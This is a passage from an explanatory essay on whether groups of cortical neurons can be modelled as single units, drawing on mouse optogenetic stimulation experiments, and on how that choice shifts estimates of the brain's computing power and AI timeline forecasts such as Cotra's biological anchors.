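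Dalgleish and colleagues studied the upper layers of the mouse's barrel cortex. They gave neurons there a light-sensitive protein and trained mice to lick for a reward whenever light activated those neurons. At first the light covered a large area. The team then weakened it, switched to beams aimed at 200 individual neurons, and finally tested subsets of as few as five. They selected neurons for containing the protein, not for responding to a particular touch. On average, slightly under half of the targeted neurons responded, so the team used imaging to count those that did.

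The mice's detection rate rose from near its minimum to near its maximum over a narrow range:

| Point on the detection curve | Active target neurons |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14 |
| 50% | 22 |
| 90% | 37 |

These are averages over 11 sessions with six mice, and the threshold varied by about nine neurons between sessions. Each stimulated neuron fired about ten spikes, so the mice could detect roughly 140 spikes. In an earlier experiment with less precise light, Huber and colleagues put the threshold at about 60 neurons and 300 spikes. Detection also improved with practice, rising from 17% to 28% between the first and second sessions in mice tested repeatedly with 25 to 50 target neurons. The gain was about the same whether the team stimulated the same neurons or different ones.

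Fourteen neurons are therefore enough for one yes-or-no signal in this task. That isn't the size of a natural ensemble, because the researchers assembled the group and made it fire unusually hard. The mice could tell that something had happened, but the result doesn't show whether they could tell one group of 14 from another.

The experiment offers some evidence about whether a single unit could represent the whole patch of cortex. The microscope covered roughly 2,700 neurons per session. If each fired once a second, independently of the others, they would produce 1,350 spikes on average in half a second, with a standard deviation of 37, so another 140 spikes would be easy to detect from the total. But if the neurons had a noise correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation would be 194, and a rise of 140 would often be hard to distinguish from random variation.

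The actual rise was probably smaller, because more of the neighbouring neurons became less active as more targets fired. Licking depended closely on the number of active targets, but neither the activation nor the suppression of neighbours reliably predicted it in new data. A model that tracked only the patch's average activity might therefore miss what the mice noticed.

### Two neurons that activate a group

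In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles* (Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues, 2019), Yuste's group chose neurons according to their role. Mice learned to lick when they saw a moving striped pattern, the "Go" stimulus, and not to lick when the stripes were rotated 90 degrees. The team then looked for groups of neurons in the primary visual cortex that repeatedly fired together during the Go stimulus. These Go ensembles had about 14 neurons, scattered among neurons from other groups.

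The ensemble was more reliable than its members. It appeared in 88% of Go presentations, although only about 6.5 of its 14 neurons were active together. Simple redundancy in a pool of neurons could explain this, because if each of the 14 were independently active in 46% of presentations, at least three would be active in 99% of them.

Stimulating individual members gave a different result. The team used a statistical model to find the neurons whose activity best predicted the ensemble's activity and that had the strongest links to the other members. They made the stripes fainter so that the mice performed worse, then stimulated two of these neurons during the Go stimulus. The score below is the percentage of Go trials on which the mice licked minus the percentage of other trials on which they licked by mistake.

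| | Faint stripes alone | With two chosen neurons stimulated |
|---|---|---|
| Presentations in which the ensemble appeared | 47% | 92% |
| Active ensemble neurons when the mouse licked correctly | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| Score | 58% | 83% |

When the team stimulated other members of the same ensemble, it appeared in only 48% of presentations, no more often than without stimulation. If the neurons had been identical, stimulating any two should have worked equally well. A model that merged the 14 neurons into one unit could not reproduce the difference.

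Carrillo-Reid and colleagues conclude that activating an ensemble can be necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Their evidence for necessity is weaker than it first appears. When they stimulated 6 to 13 neurons outside the ensemble during the Go stimulus, the ensemble appeared in only 4% of presentations, but the mice's score fell only from 82% to 67%. To score 67%, the mice must have licked on at least that share of Go trials, so they usually responded correctly when the ensemble hadn't appeared. Other neurons must have carried enough of the signal for the mice to respond, perhaps including some that the microscope couldn't detect.

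To test whether the ensemble was sufficient, the team stimulated the two neurons while the mice looked at a grey screen. This activated the full ensemble in only about 5% of trials. The mice scored 71% in those trials and 18% when the ensemble was only partly active. If these are the percentages of trials with a lick, about five times as many licks followed partial activation as full activation. The team also couldn't choose which trials activated the full ensemble, so an alert mouse may have been more likely both to complete the pattern and to lick. Stimulating a single neuron never recalled the Go ensemble, although it had recalled the artificial ensembles of 2016.

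Also in 2019, James Marshel and colleagues stimulated neurons in the mouse visual cortex that preferred the same angle (*Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*). Once the number stimulated reached a critical level, many other neurons with related preferences became active, as in the example of the 100-neuron assembly. The mice then responded as if they had seen that angle. Smaller groups in layer 5 were as effective as larger ones in the upper layers, so the number of neurons needed depends on the layer. *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior* (2022) reports that experiments of this kind have activated 10 to 30 neurons at once.

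### Newer experiments and their definitions

*Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025) describes experiments that stimulated groups of neurons with the same preferred angle while the mouse saw no image. The rest of the network became more active in a pattern that either matched or opposed the group's preference, depending on the group's size. A merged unit could include this effect, but it would need a more complicated rule than "send out the average".

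Neurons in the same small area can also have different roles. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025) studied illusory contours, edges that people see between shapes where the image has no line. Some neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex respond to these contours, while others respond to the real segments around them. In 24 sessions with four mice, the team stimulated each group separately and found that the neurons for illusory contours can drive pattern completion within the area. Averaging both groups into one unit would lose the distinction between inferred and real edges.

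*Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026) notes that neurons with the same preferred angle are scattered across the mouse visual cortex, so the researchers had to target them one by one. They trained a decoder on responses to real images, and it could then classify the activity produced by stimulating such a group without any image. The group's signal therefore resembled a natural one. But a modeller who divided the cortex into small blocks and averaged each block would mix neurons with many preferences.

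These experiments also define ensembles in different ways. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues looked for neurons that repeatedly fired together, other teams grouped neurons by preferred angle, and Dalgleish and colleagues made up their own groups. *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions* (2025) trained a classifier to tell from neural activity whether a mouse was pushing or pulling, and used the neurons with the largest weights. Each definition is suitable for testing whether some neurons affect behaviour. But the definitions would divide the same tissue into different groups, so there is no agreed number of ensembles to use in estimates of the brain's computing power.

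### Existing counts by group

Kurzweil nevertheless published such a count in his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*. He divided the neocortex into about 300 million "pattern recognizers" of roughly 100 neurons each. He assumed that each recognizer runs 100 cycles per second and needs 3,000 calculations per cycle, which gives a total of 9e13 calculations per second, or about 1e14. His 1999 estimate, based on synapses, was about 200 times higher.

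Kurzweil's new total is lower because the 1999 estimate had every synapse active 200 times a second, not because grouping the neurons saved any arithmetic. His allowance of 3,000 calculations per cycle for 100 neurons is equivalent to 3,000 calculations per neuron per second. If each neuron has 1,000 synapses, that is three calculations per synapse per second, compared with one in the reference brain. A count by synapses with a modern firing rate would have been just as low.

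Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated 1e18 FLOP/s for a network of individual spiking neurons and 1e15 for a model of neural populations. But the higher figure assumes updates at every time step, and the reference brain needs only 1e14 FLOP/s for synaptic events if silent synapses are skipped. By that comparison, skipping them reduces the computation more than replacing neurons with populations does.

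In his long report, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Carlsmith also says that averaging over groups of neurons, or summarising them, suggests smaller budgets than his estimate of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, "possibly much smaller". With more time, he would have investigated this question first. Part of his reasoning is the argument from noise, which Meister also made to him.

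Carlsmith also cites Wärnberg and Kumar (2017), who suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons stays within a space of about ten dimensions. Suppose the reference brain consists of 2e7 networks of 5,000 neurons, each network described by ten variables that change 100 times a second. If every variable in one network can affect every variable in another, linking two networks takes 100 operations per update. The brain would need 2e12 operations per second if each network received input from ten others, but 1e14 if it received input from 500. Using fewer variables therefore doesn't guarantee a large reduction in computation, because the connections between them can require many operations. Ten dimensions also looks low, since the larger recordings found far more.

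Mental arithmetic involves far more neural activity than the number of operations a computer needs for the same task. Sandberg concludes from such cases that an AI designed from scratch might need computing power only for higher-level representations, not for billions of neural firings. This argument doesn't depend on neurons forming pools, because the AI needn't work like a brain at all. But it doesn't provide an estimate of the computing power needed, and Sandberg says nobody can give one until they understand intelligence.

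### What merging could save

The possible saving depends mainly on how many other ensembles each ensemble receives input from. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published estimate. If an ensemble has *n* neurons, receives input from *k* ensembles and updates *f* times a second, and each input takes one operation per update, the reference brain needs

*operations per second = (1e11 / n) × k × f*

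With ensembles of 200 there are 5e8 units. Each contains 200 neurons with 1,000 synapses, or 200,000 incoming synapses in all.

At one extreme, all the members of an ensemble share the same sources and targets. Between two connected ensembles there are then 200 × 200, or 40,000, synapses, and the model replaces them with one connection. The brain's 1e14 synapses become 2.5e9 connections. At the other extreme, all 200,000 synapses come from different ensembles. The model then has nothing to merge and still needs 1e14 connections. The table shows the totals at 100 updates per second:

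| Ensembles that each one receives input from | Synapses replaced by each connection | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40,000 | 2.5e11 |
| 50 | 4,000 | 2.5e12 |
| 500 | 400 | 2.5e13 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 1e14 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 1e15 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 1e16 |

The range covers more than four orders of magnitude, although every row has the same ensembles and the same number of synapses. The ensemble model needs less arithmetic than the reference brain's 1e14 synaptic events per second only if each merged connection replaces more than 100 synapses, because the model updates each connection 100 times a second, while a synapse handles only one spike in that time.

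A program could also skip inactive ensembles. If active neurons fire 50 times a second, the reference brain's average of one spike per second allows 2% of ensembles to be active at once. Skipping the rest would reduce the totals to between 5e9 and 2e14. This saving comes from sparse neural firing, and a model of individual synapses already benefits from it.

The formula also leaves out the arithmetic within each unit. Kurzweil's 3,000 calculations per update would add 1.5e14 operations per second for 5e8 units, far more than the connections need in the first three rows. The lowest totals are possible only if an ensemble's response to its inputs is very simple. The critical numbers and changes of direction in the stimulation experiments suggest that the response isn't always that simple, though a few dozen operations might be enough to compute it.

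Larger ensembles reduce the total operations per second if the number of inputs stays the same. With *k* = 500, ensembles of 20 need 2.5e14 operations per second and ensembles of 20,000 need 2.5e11. But a neuron with 1,000 synapses can't receive input from every member of an ensemble of 20,000, so complete sharing is impossible at that size. As ensembles get larger, the model depends more on the assumption that any member can represent the rest.

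### What the wiring suggests

The lowest total in the table looks implausible because it would require each neuron to receive all its input from just five groups of identical neurons, and every member of its own ensemble to receive input from the same five. Such wiring would divide the cortex into separate blocks, but the ensembles in the mouse experiments are scattered and overlapping.

In 2025 the MICrONS project, which mapped the synapses in a piece of mouse visual cortex and recorded the activity of many of its neurons, reported that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect. This "like-to-like" rule is what one would expect if assemblies exist, and it makes treating some groups of neurons as single units more plausible. But most of a neuron's connections can still be with dissimilar neurons. If a tenth of its possible partners resemble it and it is twice as likely to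 connect to those, only 18% of its connections would be with similar neurons.

Even random wiring would allow some merging, because neurons connect mostly with others nearby. If a neuron draws its 1,000 inputs at random from 100,000 neurons, those neurons form 500 ensembles of 200, and an ensemble receives about 400 synapses from each. The total is then 2.5e13 operations per second, as in the third row of the table. If it draws them from a million neurons, each ensemble receives input from 5,000 others and the total is 2.5e14. These sizes are assumptions, but both totals are within a factor of four of the reference brain's 1e14.

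Inhibitory neurons might be easier to merge into one unit than excitatory ones. Dalgleish and colleagues cite evidence that strong stimulation of one excitatory neuron in the upper layers activates about 30% of nearby inhibitory neurons but only about 2% of the excitatory ones. Because inhibitory neurons respond to so many of the same inputs, they may behave more like a pool. However, *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity* finds that their connections depend partly on what the neurons respond to.

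All these totals also assume that the neurons in an ensemble are similar enough for a model to merge them. They don't seem to be in the visual cortex, where the evidence is best, because adding neurons well beyond the first few hundred still adds information. An experimenter could test this more directly with the same stimulation methods, by activating different random halves of a supposed pool with the same number of spikes and comparing the effects on the rest of the brain and on behaviour. If the effects were the same, a single unit could replace the pool. The Go ensemble has already failed a simple version of this test, since stimulating two of its members recalled the group and stimulating others did not.

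## What the choice of unit does to AI forecasts

Estimates of the brain's computing power now range from about 2.5e13 FLOP/s, if the units are ensembles wired at random to their neighbours, to 2e21 FLOP/s, if a deep network replaces every neuron. A forecaster who bases a prediction on the brain has to pick a number in that range. The choice can move a predicted date by several years, but it can multiply the predicted cost of running an AI by nearly a hundred million.

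### From FLOP/s to a date

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy presented the best-known forecast of this kind in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She asked when AI might become "transformative", meaning that it changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* summarises her question as how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when someone will be able to pay for it.

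The first step is to estimate the brain's computing power. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) describes this estimate as a plain synapse count, in which 1e15 synapses, at one spike per second and one FLOP per event, give 1e15 FLOP/s. Cotra raises this to 1e16 for several calculations.

The second step turns computing speed into a total amount of training. There is no single obvious way to do this, so Cotra used six "biological anchors". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to her report, gives these central values and weights:

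| Anchor | What training is assumed to require | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 17 minutes | 1e32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, one parameter per byte of the genome | 1e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
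| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 1e37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six are too low.

In the neural network anchors, the model does as much arithmetic per second of experience as the brain does. Its size determines how many training examples it needs, and the "horizon" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. The training total is then

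*FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples*

The third step is to estimate when a developer could afford that much computing. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Her median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

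Using six anchors doesn't hedge the forecast against a wrong unit because, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out, all six rest on one way of counting the brain's operations. Even the evolution anchor needs a rule for counting what a worm's neurons do, since it assumes about 1e21 animals alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm.

The anchors also respond differently to a change in the brain estimate. If the estimate rises 100-fold, the lifetime anchor's requirement rises 100-fold. In the neural network anchors, a higher estimate means a model with more parameters, which needs more examples. If the number of examples grows in proportion to parameters, the same 100-fold change raises the requirement 10,000-fold.

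### What a factor of 100 is worth in years

When computing power is the only obstacle and it grows at a steady rate, a higher requirement delays the date by

*log(increase in the requirement) / log(growth per year)*

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at five times a year since 2020. At that rate a 100-fold increase takes 2.9 years to make up, and a 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7. The next table also shows the delay from replacing 1e15 FLOP/s with 2e21, assuming that the training requirement rises in proportion:

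| What grows | Growth per year | Delay for a 100-fold increase | Delay from 1e15 to 2e21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and better algorithms together | 10.7× | 1.9 years | 6 years |
| Training compute alone | 5× | 2.9 years | 9 years |
| Compute and algorithms, as Cotra assumed | 3.6× | 3.6 years | 11 years |
| Power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 5.0 years | 16 years |
| Chip performance per dollar, with spending fixed | 1.49× | 11.5 years | 36 years |

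The unit therefore matters most if growth slows, and it may. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* partly attributes the leading companies' rapid growth to their taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once that share is large, their growth depends more on how fast the industry makes chips. A high brain estimate would push the date into those slower years.

The 10.7 and 3.6 come from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, which traces most of Cotra's error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Based on one study of image classifiers, she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the actual figure was nearer 200%. Compounded over six years, the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 is a factor of nearly 700, so the mistake about growth affected the forecast as much as a brain estimate wrong by almost three orders of magnitude would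 have. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

That is weak evidence that the brain figure was not the main problem, because 2030 matches what many forecasters now expect rather than anything that has happened. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the compute needed for human-level AI was always the hard part, and that Cotra got it badly wrong. It argues that averaging several anchors helps only if the reasoning behind each is sound, and that including an anchor based almost entirely on worms suggests the reasoning was unsound.

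Another adjustment in Cotra's model is about as uncertain as the choice of unit. She judged AI to be roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, objects that most of these comparisons would have produced much the same estimate in 2000 or 2040, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

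### What forecasters use now

Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 rely less on estimates of the brain's computing power to set their dates. Many extrapolate the "time horizons" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is how long a person would take to do the hardest tasks an AI can just manage. This method needs no unit of computation, but forecasters must guess how long a horizon is enough. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team guessed that AI would seriously speed up its own development once its horizon reached somewhere between a few weeks and a few months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reportedly kept the structure of Cotra's model but replaced the anchors with his own estimate of the compute required.

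Some models of how much computation AI would need to run still use estimates of the brain's computing power. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, assumes that the hardest tasks need about as much computation as a brain. It takes Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, or about 3e22 FLOP a year, and raises it to 1e24 FLOP a year (about 3e16 FLOP/s) because the brain is so efficient, with an uncertainty of two orders of magnitude either way.

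Such models don't take the logarithm of the compute estimate, so when a change of unit raises or lowers that estimate, the result changes in proportion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that an Nvidia H100 chip delivers 1e15 useful FLOP/s and costs $2.50 an hour at scale. A machine that needs 1e14 FLOP/s would then cost 25 cents an hour, and one that needs 2e21 would cost $5 million an hour. Sharma calculates that the world's energy supply could run 2e25 FLOP/s, enough for two billion brains at his estimate of 1e16 each. The same supply could run 200 billion brains at 1e14 each, or 10,000 at 2e21.

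### A lifetime beside a training run

Thirty years is about 1e9 seconds, so multiplying a brain estimate in FLOP/s by 1e9 gives a lifetime total. Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known, at about 5e26 FLOP. Developers may since have finished larger runs that have no published estimate.

| How the brain's operations are counted | FLOP/s | FLOP in 30 years | Compared with Grok 4 |
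|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles of 200, each with 500 inputs | 2.5e13 | 2.5e22 | 1/20,000 |
| Reference brain, one FLOP per synaptic event | 1e14 | 1e23 | 1/5,000 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 1e15 | 1e24 | 1/500 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM for every neuron | 1.1e18 | 1.1e27 | 2 times |
| Seven-layer network for every neuron | 2e21 | 2e30 | 4,000 times |

The lifetime anchor's 1e28 is much higher than the 1e24 in the third row because Cotra adjusted the plain product upwards. She did this partly because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's.

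The synapse count could still be right even though developers have used 500 times Carlsmith's lifetime total of 1e24 without producing a machine that can do everything a person can. That total would be enough only with software that learns as well as the brain does, and nobody has such software. The total also leaves out whatever evolution contributed before birth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that this contribution is large, because the genome holds only billions of bits, too few in their view to pass on the results of vastly more computation than a brain itself performs.

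The successes of current AI also don't show that neurons are simple. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and a growing number of those that take hours. They do this with about 1/4,000 of the compute in the table's last row, which is strong evidence against the claim that a machine needs 2e30 FLOP to learn those tasks. But the brain could still be doing 2e21 FLOP/s' worth of useful work by a method that AI developers never need to copy.

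Training compute would reach even 2e30 FLOP about five years after Grok 4 if it kept growing fivefold each year, or about nine years after if growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year.

### Two estimates a million times apart

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers 1e14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound on what it takes to run a human-level AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computing power at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. Both estimates draw on Carlsmith's report.

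| | Byrnes | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Synaptic event | Single neuron |
| Starting point | 1e13 to 1e14 events per second | 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s |
| Adjustment | One FLOP per event | 1,000 times for each neuron's complexity, 100 times for decisions not to fire |
| Premise that carries the result | A programmer can rewrite what the brain does without simulating its cells | A real neuron does the work of about 1,000 artificial ones |

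Byrnes calls his figure conservative because he thinks software that runs the brain's learning method directly would need perhaps a further 100 times less computing power, though he doesn't try to justify that factor in detail. He compares this to emulating the Super Nintendo, whose processor ran at about 3 MHz. A perfectly faithful emulator needed a 3 GHz computer, while playable ones ran on 25 MHz computers. The comparison assumes that somebody knows which details of the brain can be left out. If learning needed 1,000 FLOPs per synapse per second, as it might if complicated chemistry at each synapse matters, the reference brain would need 1e17 FLOP/s.

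Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take their factor of 1,000 from Beniaguev and colleagues' deep network. They say it predicted recordings from living tissue, but it imitated a simulated neuron. Their range doesn't overstate what that network requires, but it is 90 to 900 times higher than the 1.1e18 FLOP/s that the smallest Branch-ELM needs to do as well.

Their second factor overcounts synaptic work. They argue that a neuron computes whenever it decides whether to fire, and that counting only spikes is like measuring a file by counting its 1s. This is a fair reason to include firing decisions, but they also multiply the synaptic work by 100, even though a synapse gives the neuron nothing new to add when no spike arrives. In the reference brain, 100 decisions per neuron per second at 13 FLOPs each, the number needed for one step of Izhikevich's model, come to 1.3e14 FLOP/s. Adding that to 1e14 for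 synaptic events roughly doubles the total.

The brain estimate also affects the forecast in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely" less than one might expect. The paper multiplies ten probabilities to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The step that depends most on brain compute, an AI that costs less than $25 an hour to run, has a probability of 16%. Setting it to 100% raises the result to 2.5%. Also raising the probability of producing enough chips and power from 46% to 100% brings the result to about 5%. Someone who accepted Byrnes's figure could still agree that transformative AI by 2043 is unlikely.

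### Memory, experience and method

An RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, performs about 8e13 FLOP/s, so it nearly matches Byrnes's figure. But it has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read about 1e12 bytes per second. If each of the reference brain's synapses has a weight that takes up one byte, and every synaptic event requires reading one weight, then the brain needs:

- 1.2 cards for the arithmetic
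- 100 cards to read the weights fast enough
- about 4,200 cards to store them

Memory would therefore be a much tighter limit than FLOP/s. Byrnes answers that an adult brain stores perhaps 10 gigabytes of useful information, which one gaming card could hold and read 100 times a second. That is about 0.001 bits per synapse, against the 4.7 that Bartol and colleagues inferred from the sizes of spines. So Byrnes counts arithmetic by the synapse but cannot count storage the same way. He may be right, since a network can store far less than its synapses could hold, but the claim that a gaming card is enough depends on this low estimate of storage.

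AI learning is also limited by the time it takes to gain experience, which no count of operations includes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that an AI learning to bake a hundred soufflés, improving its recipe after each one, can't do it much faster than a human cook, however quickly it computes. They estimate a 40% chance that developers will find a way around this by 2043, for instance by using simulations or having many machines learn in parallel.

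Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also accept that AI may differ from brains as much as aeroplanes differ from birds, and could need far less computation or far more. They guess an 80% chance that the requirement is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. Since they put the brain at 1e20 to 1e21, that range extends down to 1e16, close to the synapse-based estimates they reject.
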